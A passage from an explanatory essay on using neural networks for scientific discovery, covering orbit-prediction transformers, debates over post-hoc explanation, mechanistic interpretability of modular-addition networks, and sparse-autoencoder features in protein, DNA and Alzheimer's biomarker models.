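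*JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes another network, trained on simulated positions and velocities without any physical labels. Its internal frequencies were proportional to the size of the orbit raised to the power −1.4991, close to the −1.5 in Kepler's third law. The researchers knew which relation to look for, so the result confirms that the network had captured a known regularity but does not show that it could reveal an unknown one.

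### Did the test destroy what it was looking for?

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) object that fine-tuning changes the network it is supposed to examine. They repeated the orbit experiment without changing the trained transformer, fitting only a linear probe to its internal activations. On 50 sets of orbits unlike those in training, the probe's estimates of the force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. A linear probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the transformer had already computed much of what is needed to get forces from positions.

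They also found that fine-tuning had weakened the network's information about speed and distance, but not about mass. They blame the narrow data, in which every star had the mass of the Sun. That criticism applies to the test on our solar system, but not to the search for formulas, in which Vafa and colleagues used stars of many different masses. In a simulation of a supernova, fine-tuning instead made the original network seem to have learned more than it had. It cut the error in estimating energy from 140 to 18 per cent, although the original network had not learned to predict the explosion at all.

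This is good evidence that the transformer contained more information about gravity than Vafa and colleagues had found. The recovered formula still falls short of Newton's law, since symbolic regression on the probe's output gave 1/r² plus a leftover term, without the product of the masses. The probe also doesn't show that the transformer uses this information to predict orbits. The two teams were testing different abilities. A network may contain the force in a readable form but fail to use it when learning a new task, and a scientist who wants to apply the network to a new problem needs the network to use it.

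Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the bins and added physics to the training. In one version, the transformer also had to output each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Over five training runs, this cut the average squared error of its forecasts from 0.86 to 0.14 square AU. The advantage shrank when the researchers gave both versions the velocities and masses as inputs, so part of the gain came from extra information.

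Better forecasts did not always come with better physics. When Christou and colleagues built the geometry of pairs of bodies into a network, the network's position error fell by more than two-thirds, but the angular momentum of its predicted orbits drifted more. Another version had to predict how its internal description of a planet would change from moment to moment. After fine-tuning, its predicted force directions matched the true ones better than the plain transformer's did, scoring 0.54 compared with 0.34, where 1 is perfect. That result comes from a single training run and is open to the objection Internò and colleagues raise against fine-tuning.

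### From phenomenon to model to explanation

*Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) draws the moral from the contrast between the transformer and the graph network that "predictive equivalence is not mechanistic equivalence". Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, turn this into a general argument. They describe a chain

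f ← h ← g

in which f is the phenomenon, h a model that approximates it, and g an explanation that approximates the model. An explanation might be a set of Shapley values, a heat map or a formula from symbolic regression.

Researchers check the first link by comparing the model's predictions with what happened. They check the second by comparing the explanation with the model, which is a test of faithfulness. Neither check uses the *structure* of the phenomenon, by which Oh and Jin mean its causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organisation. A model and its explanation could therefore pass both checks without anyone having compared the explanation with how the phenomenon works.

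In the first of three cases that support the argument, networks detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays partly from the markers that label the left or right side of the body, because the positive and negative images came from different sources. Heat maps accurately showed this reliance but did not distinguish the markers from signs of disease. The problem became clear when the networks were tested at new hospitals and lost about half their performance.

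In the second case, the misleading feature accompanies the disease in every case anyone can test. Suppose staff always position sick patients differently from healthy ones. A network that detects the position and one that detects the disease will then make the same predictions on all available data, so researchers can't distinguish them by collecting more of it. Testing one sick patient in a healthy patient's position could show which feature a network relies on, but a researcher has to know enough about the disease to arrange that test.

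The third case has no misleading feature. Two models predict the phenomenon correctly on every input but calculate their answers in different ways, and only one works the way the phenomenon does. Both models pass both checks. If a scientist happens to have the right model and believes its explanation, that belief is correct by luck, because the same evidence would have supported the other model's explanation, which is wrong about the phenomenon.

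A natural reply is to build the structure into the model, as Lemos and colleagues did. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation may then describe the phenomenon correctly, but they point out that the structure came from the researcher, not from the two checks. This reply also works only at the level of detail the design fixes. The graph network must include something that acts as a force between each pair of bodies, but the three layers of artificial neurons that calculate it correspond to nothing in the solar system.

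### How it works and how it might work

Oh and Jin distinguish two kinds of explanation that a scientist may hope to get from the chain. On the *strong reading*, it gives a *how-actually* explanation, which describes how the phenomenon in fact works. On the *weak reading*, it gives a *how-possibly* explanation, which describes how the phenomenon might work and which others can then investigate. They reject the strong reading but accept the weak one, provided that something outside the chain, such as established theory or an experiment, makes the possibility worth taking seriously.

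Orbits are an unusually clean example of their third case. A program can calculate a planet's path by adding up small changes due to gravity, or it can find the planet's place on an ellipse. For one planet and one star, both methods give the same positions, so no test of accuracy can distinguish them. A faithful description of the program would mention a force only if it used the first method.

Although Vafa and colleagues describe their simulated orbits as Newtonian, they generated them by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse without calculating any force. A network that continued ellipses would have matched the program that generated its data fairly well. Newton's law would have been useful in a simulation of planets heavy enough to disturb each other, because their paths would not be exact ellipses. Lemos and colleagues had such disturbances in their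 data, especially among the moons.

Their result also fits Oh and Jin's account. The network predicted accelerations to within about 0.2 per cent, and the formula described its force function well. But the formula counts as a law of force only because of Newton's second and third laws, for which physicists have centuries of other evidence. If nobody had known the law of gravitation, the formula would have been an excellent hypothesis, which astronomers could have tested on comets or on moons that the researchers had left out.

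The argument is less convincing for counterfactual structure than for mechanism. Suppose a model correctly predicts the orbit for any mass of the star, including masses that an experimenter has chosen at random. We can then use its predictions to learn how the orbit would change if the star were heavier, even if its internal calculation is nothing like gravity. Oh and Jin could answer that somebody has to know that the masses were chosen at random, which is again knowledge from outside the chain. But it is often much easier to find out how the data arose than to find out the mechanism. Their argument also doesn't affect the kind of inference that Laura made about school grades, because an association is a fact about outcomes.

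### Does it matter that the model is opaque?

Oh and Jin discuss a reliabilist view, which they associate with the philosopher J. M. Durán, that a model's good record of tracking a phenomenon can justify a belief without any account of how the model works. They accept this view when the belief is a prediction. An astronomer using the transformer of Vafa and colleagues would have good reason to believe its forecast of a simulated planet's position next week, and would gain nothing from the five formulas.

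The philosopher Emily Sullivan makes a larger claim for opaque models, which Oh summarises in an earlier and more favourable paper on explanations made after training, *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024). According to Sullivan, *link uncertainty* limits understanding. This is the lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon. If that evidence is strong enough, a scientist can use a model to understand something about the world even when the model's inner workings are obscure. More evidence can turn a how-possibly explanation into a how-actually one.

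Sullivan agrees with Oh and Jin that the decisive evidence comes from studying the world. Sullivan concludes that a model's opacity need not prevent understanding, while Oh and Jin conclude that removing the opacity is not enough to produce it. The graph network supports both conclusions, because researchers could learn from it without understanding the individual neurons in f, and a complete description of those neurons would not have shown that planets obey the formula.

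*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reports that the philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart also require some understanding of the model itself. The orbit studies give a practical reason for this requirement. Vafa and colleagues found no consistent law in the transformer's fine-tuned predictions, which is a good reason not to search those predictions for new physics, however accurately the model forecasts orbits. *Language Models as Models of Language* also says that how-possibly explanations differ from just-so stories because they lead to further investigation. A folk theory could therefore become a respectable hypothesis if somebody tested it.

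Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, also distinguish explanations of models from explanations of the world. In their glossary, "explanation" usually means an account of how a model works, following Rudin, whereas a scientific explanation rests on causal relationships, knowledge of the subject or experimental evidence. They would keep the technical analysis of models but stop presenting it as an account of real phenomena. That seems right for the transformer but would be too strict for the graph network, because Lemos and colleagues had tied one part of their model to a physical quantity before they analysed it, and could check the resulting formula against three further years of planetary motion.

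## Modular addition and biological models: reading the computation inside a network

The orbit researchers fitted formulas to a network's outputs and probes to its internal numbers, looking for a law they already knew. *Mechanistic interpretability* is more ambitious and tries to work out, step by step, the algorithm that a network's parts carry out. One of its most complete results concerns a small network that adds whole numbers. Biologists now apply related methods to networks trained on proteins and DNA, hoping to find something nobody knows yet.

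### Adding numbers on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. As with hours on a clock, the count starts again at 0 when it reaches 113, so 100 + 20 = 7. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no hint that 5 comes after 4. It trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums, and the rest were held out.

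They found that the network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. A frequency k sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wrap around the circle, so the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Convert a and b into the cosines and sines of their angles.
2. Combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
 cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
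 sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. Give every possible answer c a score:
 cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)
4. Add up the scores from several frequencies and choose the answer with the highest total.

On an ordinary clock, each hour is 30 degrees. To add 10 and 3, the algorithm starts with angles of 300 and 90 degrees. The first has a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of −0.87, and the second has a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1. Step 2 gives

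cosine of the sum = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sine of the sum = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

These belong to an angle of 30 degrees, or one o'clock. In step 3, the answer 1 scores 1, the answer 2 scores 0.87, and the answer 7, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on the circle, the nearest wrong answer is about 3 degrees away and scores 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from the right answer's score of 1. The network therefore used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), each of which puts the numbers in a different order. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the next number up scores about −2.

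### Evidence from weights and removals

Nanda and colleagues first looked for waves in the network's parameters. They used a Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies. The table that converts input numbers into internal ones had sizeable waves at only six of 56 frequencies, and the later parts of the network used five of these. Of the 512 neurons in the middle layer, 433 closely followed a simple formula with a single frequency. The scores from step 3, summed over the five frequencies, accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs.

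A formula can fit well and still leave out something the network depends on, so the researchers also removed parts of the calculation. They measured the network's loss, the same −ln(p) as in the Centaur tests, where lower is better. When they deleted everything from the outputs except the five frequencies, the average loss fell by 70 per cent, from 0.00000024. Deleting any one of the five made the loss much higher. When they removed only the ten internal directions that carry the five cosines and five sines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 the network would have scored by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

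This is an unusually full answer to Radford and Joseph's first question. The algorithm does not account for every neuron, but removing most of what it leaves out improved the network's performance.

### Why the improvement came late

The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the held-out sums for thousands of passes through the data. After around 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the held-out sums rose quickly to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this kind of delayed improvement *grokking*.

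Once they knew the final algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They deleted the five frequencies from each version and measured how much worse it did on the training sums. In the first 1,400 passes the network memorised the sums, and the five frequencies did not matter. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400 deleting them did more and more damage, so the network was coming to rely on the circular algorithm, although its held-out score barely moved. After pass 9,400, *weight decay*, a form of regularisation that keeps shrinking the parameters, removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with the algorithm.

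Without weight decay or some other regularisation, the networks never improved on held-out sums. With enough training data, there was no delay before they improved. The score jumped suddenly, but the change inside the network was gradual. The researchers could measure that change only because they had already worked out what computation the network would end up performing, and they had no general way to predict when a jump would come.

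### The Clock and the Pizza

A network trained on modular addition can also learn a different algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with constant attention, which always weights the inputs equally. They found the algorithm described above, which they named the *Clock*, in a network with ordinary attention, and a different one, the *Pizza*, in a network with constant attention.

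The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the straight line joining the two numbers on the circle. For 10 and 3 on an ordinary clock, this midpoint is about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge, at an angle of 15 degrees clockwise from twelve. Doubling the angle gives 30 degrees, or one o'clock. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to find that line, or the pizza slice around it.

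This goes wrong when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. The scores show the same weakness:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite sides of a circle. Using several circles solves this, because numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. Zhong and colleagues studied a network with constant attention that added perfectly when it used all its circles. When they isolated single circles, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs, and the Clock formula explained about 75 per cent.

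The researchers then varied the strength of attention between these two extremes. Stronger attention made networks more likely to use the Clock than the Pizza, and wider networks needed stronger attention before they switched. Many networks used neither method. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and 12 per cent or less of the deeper ones did.

Radford and Joseph's second question concerns causes in the world, but the rules of addition were the same for every network. The networks differed in their design and training.

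### Were there really two algorithms?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the difference between the Clock and the Pizza. They studied all the neurons that share a frequency as a group, in hundreds of trained networks. Before its final simple operation, each neuron in the first layer after attention computes roughly

cos(2πfa/n + φ) + cos(2πfb/n + ψ)

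Here f is the frequency, n is the number at which counting starts again, and φ and ψ are the neuron's learned shifts. If the two shifts are equal in every neuron, the group keeps only the midpoint of the two numbers, as in the Pizza. If the shifts are unrelated, the group keeps the position of each number separately.

The shifts were mostly equal or nearly equal with both kinds of attention. Even a network that Zhong and colleagues had released as an example of the Clock had the Pizza's midpoints. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that both designs carry out the same algorithm, and that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

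This is strong evidence against a clean division into two algorithms, at least in the first layer, but the networks are not identical. In the two examples that Zhong and colleagues examined, the score of the right answer depended heavily on the distance between a and b with constant attention, and much less with ordinary attention. The remaining disagreement is partly about how similar two calculations must be to count as one algorithm. Design also matters. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that a network without attention kept both positions when it received its two inputs side by side instead of added together.

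*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes one abstract algorithm for all these designs. As Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues summarise it, the networks approximate the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5 is 8. Each frequency similarly narrows down the answer, and together the frequencies determine it. The paper also corrects a detail in the account by Nanda and colleagues, who had fitted the neurons with products of waves. Neurons in the first layer mostly add a wave for *a* to a wave for *b*, and products appear only in later layers.

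### What training decides

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment on networks trained to add modulo 31, with 256 neurons in their first layer. During training, some neurons receive much larger corrections to their parameters than others. The researchers made the corrections equally large for every neuron. They kept the direction of the corrections, the data, the starting values and everything else the same.

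To count how many neurons a network was using, they measured the size a of each neuron's outgoing weights and calculated

effective number of neurons = (Σa)² / Σa²

If four neurons have sizes 1, 1, 0 and 0, the effective number is 2²/2 = 2. If all four have size 1, it is 4²/4 = 4. Equal corrections raised this number from about 154 to 254 out of 256. It was lower without them because weight decay shrinks every neuron, and small corrections cannot offset this. Both kinds of network used the same circular algorithm, and accuracy on held-out sums fell only from 99.8 to 97.6 per cent. The networks that spread the computation over more neurons were more robust when the researchers deleted some at random, while the others learned subtraction about twice as fast.

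| What differed | What it affected |
|---|---|
| Strength of attention | How far the scores depend on the distance between the two numbers |
| Inputs added together or side by side | Whether the first layer keeps the midpoint or both positions |
| Random starting values | Which frequency wins in each neuron |
| Size of each neuron's corrections | How many neurons share the work |
| Weight decay or other regularisation | Whether the late improvement happens at all |

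The third row comes from *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), which describes the frequencies in a neuron as competing in a lottery, with the starting values as tickets.

Waves can represent modular addition, but *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that this does not explain why training finds them. The paper looks for the reason in the statistics of the training sums, which shape the earliest corrections and so favour certain waves. A full answer to the second question would cover both the data and the training, as Biderman and colleagues argued. Researchers can vary the data and the training separately in a small network, which they could not do with the pneumonia patients of 1987.

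The new knowledge is about neural networks, not addition, since the trigonometric identities are centuries old. We cannot tell from perfect accuracy which calculation a network performs, and a network can make steady progress while its test score stays flat. It is less clear how far these lessons extend, because Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to understand one tiny network with one simple task.

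### Sparse autoencoders and protein motifs

Nobody knows the right algorithm for predicting proteins, so a network that does it well might contain something new. A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) describes how the protein language model ESM-2 learned by predicting hidden residues, about 15 per cent of the total, from the rest. A small version of ESM-2 represents each residue by 320 internal numbers, which rarely have a clear meaning individually.

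A *sparse autoencoder*, the tool that Movva and colleagues used to find hypotheses about headlines, rewrites such a list x as a sum of patterns:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern of 320 numbers, and each f measures how strongly that pattern is present at this residue. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing x accurately while keeping almost all the f's at zero. Because there are 10,240 patterns, each can specialise, so one might be active only where a protein binds a metal. Researchers call these patterns features too, but unlike a patient's age, they are not inputs to the model. As with the headlines, a person or another program has to name each one.

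Hou, Liu and Shen (2025), in *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, used this method to look for *motifs*, short stretches of protein that do a particular job, such as attaching to another molecule. Identifying a motif by experiment is slow, and the main database has only about 350. The researchers trained an autoencoder with 40,960 features on 2.3 million proteins, using a training objective that favoured similar features for neighbouring residues.

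They compared the features with 270 known motifs. For 114 of these, at least one feature distinguished residues inside the motif from those outside it with an AUC above 0.9. In total, 146 features met this threshold for at least one motif. Some features were more general than the motifs they matched. One matched 17 motifs, all at the same end of the protein, so it probably detects the end of the chain as much as any particular function.

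The candidates for new discoveries are among the 6,421 features that were active over short, continuous stretches of protein. There are far fewer known motifs, but many of these features may not be motifs. About 400 features respond almost exclusively to a single type of amino acid. Hou and colleagues also selected 1,404 features related to how stably a protein folds. Using only these, they predicted the effects of mutations in proteins they had kept out of the selection. The median correlation with laboratory measurements was 0.61, compared with 0.43 for ESM-2 itself on the full set of proteins. The features therefore carry information about stability. The researchers evaluated their redesigned proteins only by computer.

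When there are tens of thousands of features, some will match a known motif by luck. *RumiFold* (2026) controls for this by comparing a language model that had learned to fold proteins with an untrained version. Under a fixed rule, 13.7 per cent of the trained model's features matched known annotations, compared with 1.1 per cent of the untrained model's, so most of the matches were not due to luck. The other 86 per cent of the trained model's features could include unknown biology, but also mixtures of several properties or quirks of the autoencoder.

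### An independent test on bacterial DNA

A *prophage* is the DNA of a virus that has inserted itself into a bacterium's genome. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, reported that one feature in its autoencoder was active on prophages. *LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested this feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes it identified the prophages accurately, but in others it was active in many wrong places or hardly at all.

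On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the feature scored 0.636, a classifier trained on labelled examples using Evo 2's internal numbers scored 0.680, and the best conventional program scored about 0.79. The feature's score is good for one that emerged without any labels, but "prophage feature" describes it only roughly.

Lindsey and colleagues also manually reviewed 305 regions that at least two of the DNA models they tested had flagged as possible prophages but that were missing from the experts' reference list. They judged 22 to be likely prophages and 92 to be possible ones. The other 191 had only weak signs of a virus, were other kinds of mobile DNA, or were unlikely to be viral. So a model can find prophages that the experts' list omits, but most of its apparent discoveries may not be prophages.

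### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

Blood contains loose fragments of DNA from dead cells. The company Prima Mente used its DNA model, Pleiades, to detect Alzheimer's disease from these fragments. In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, another company, Goodfire, examined the model. The researchers expected it to rely on methylation, a chemical marking of DNA that earlier studies had linked to the disease. Probes could recover both methylation and fragment length from the model's internal activations. Attributions then traced most of its performance to nine features of a sparse autoencoder, all strongly correlated with fragment length.

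Goodfire turned this into a hypothesis that does not depend on the network, much as the mugshot study did with grooming. The researchers calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 genomic regions, kept the 11 most reliable of these 2,478 measures, and fitted a logistic regression to them. The data came from an Oxford study of 81 people, about half of whom had been diagnosed with Alzheimer's.

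They tested the fragment-length regression on 25 people from a separate group, where it had an AUC of 0.78 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.56 to 0.95). A similar regression on methylation scored 0.55 (0.29 to 0.79). The intervals are very wide because the group was so small, so the test suggests that fragment length is informative but hardly establishes that it is the better marker. The fragment-length regression did no better than chance on data about Parkinson's disease. This is expected if the marker is specific to Alzheimer's, but it could also happen if the marker works only on similar samples.

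Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may reflect a confounder instead of the disease. For example, if a clinic had stored patients' blood longer than other people's, the fragments might differ for that reason alone. Looking further inside Pleiades could not settle this, because the model received no record of how the samples were handled.

### Do networks contain explanations?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the *Explanatory View*. On this view, training data reflect regularities in the world, and a network can do well on new cases only if it has learned some of them. Learning them leaves a structure inside the network that is the reason for its predictions, so researchers can extract an explanation from the network rather than invent one.

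On this view, an explanation can be right or wrong about a network's inner steps as well as its outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation *explanatorily faithful* if its intermediate results match the network's own at each layer. Someone who described a Pizza network as a Clock would predict its answers correctly but get its steps wrong.

The addition networks support this view well, since researchers found an algorithm inside them and confirmed it by removing parts. Larger networks may be harder to understand, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it a conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that such networks learn. They also note that researchers who use a sparse autoencoder assume that a network stores its concepts as sums of a few patterns, so they may miss concepts stored in some other way. A correlation between a feature and a property is also not enough. The network must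 use the feature, and altering it should make the network mistake one kind of input for another, but the prophage test addressed only the correlation.

The main objection is that a circuit explains the network and not the cell or the disease. Ayonrinde and Jaburi largely accept this, saying that they want to explain networks and that the field of application is secondary. Kendiukhov (2026) makes the same distinction in *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models*. Kendiukhov switched off features in two models of gene activity and recorded links to the later features that changed. When the starting features already had biological labels, 51 to 69 per cent of the links joined features that shared a known biological category. With randomly chosen starting features, 22 to 26 per cent did, still at least two and a half times what chance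 would give. The models' internal links evidently reflect some biology, but a link between two features does not show that one gene controls another.

The objection seems right, and it applies even to a perfectly faithful explanation, as Oh and Jin argued. A network may have learned a regularity that comes from how people collected the data. The Stowers Institute's *Stowers scientists develop a new way to visualize what AI models learn* (2026) reports an example. The institute's researchers traced a DNA model's predictions to the individual letters that influenced them, and found that the model had learned a technical bias in the experiment along with the biology. They removed the bias mathematically, which left sequences that help position the spools on which DNA is wound.

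Extracted features are still useful as suggestions for experiments. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* (2026) examined a model that predicts how much heat a nanobody, a small type of antibody, can withstand. Some features matched residues that biologists already knew to be stabilising, and others pointed to residues that no one had studied for this purpose. A laboratory can replace one of those residues and measure whether the nanobody unfolds at a lower temperature. The result would be valid even if the interpretation of the network were wrong.
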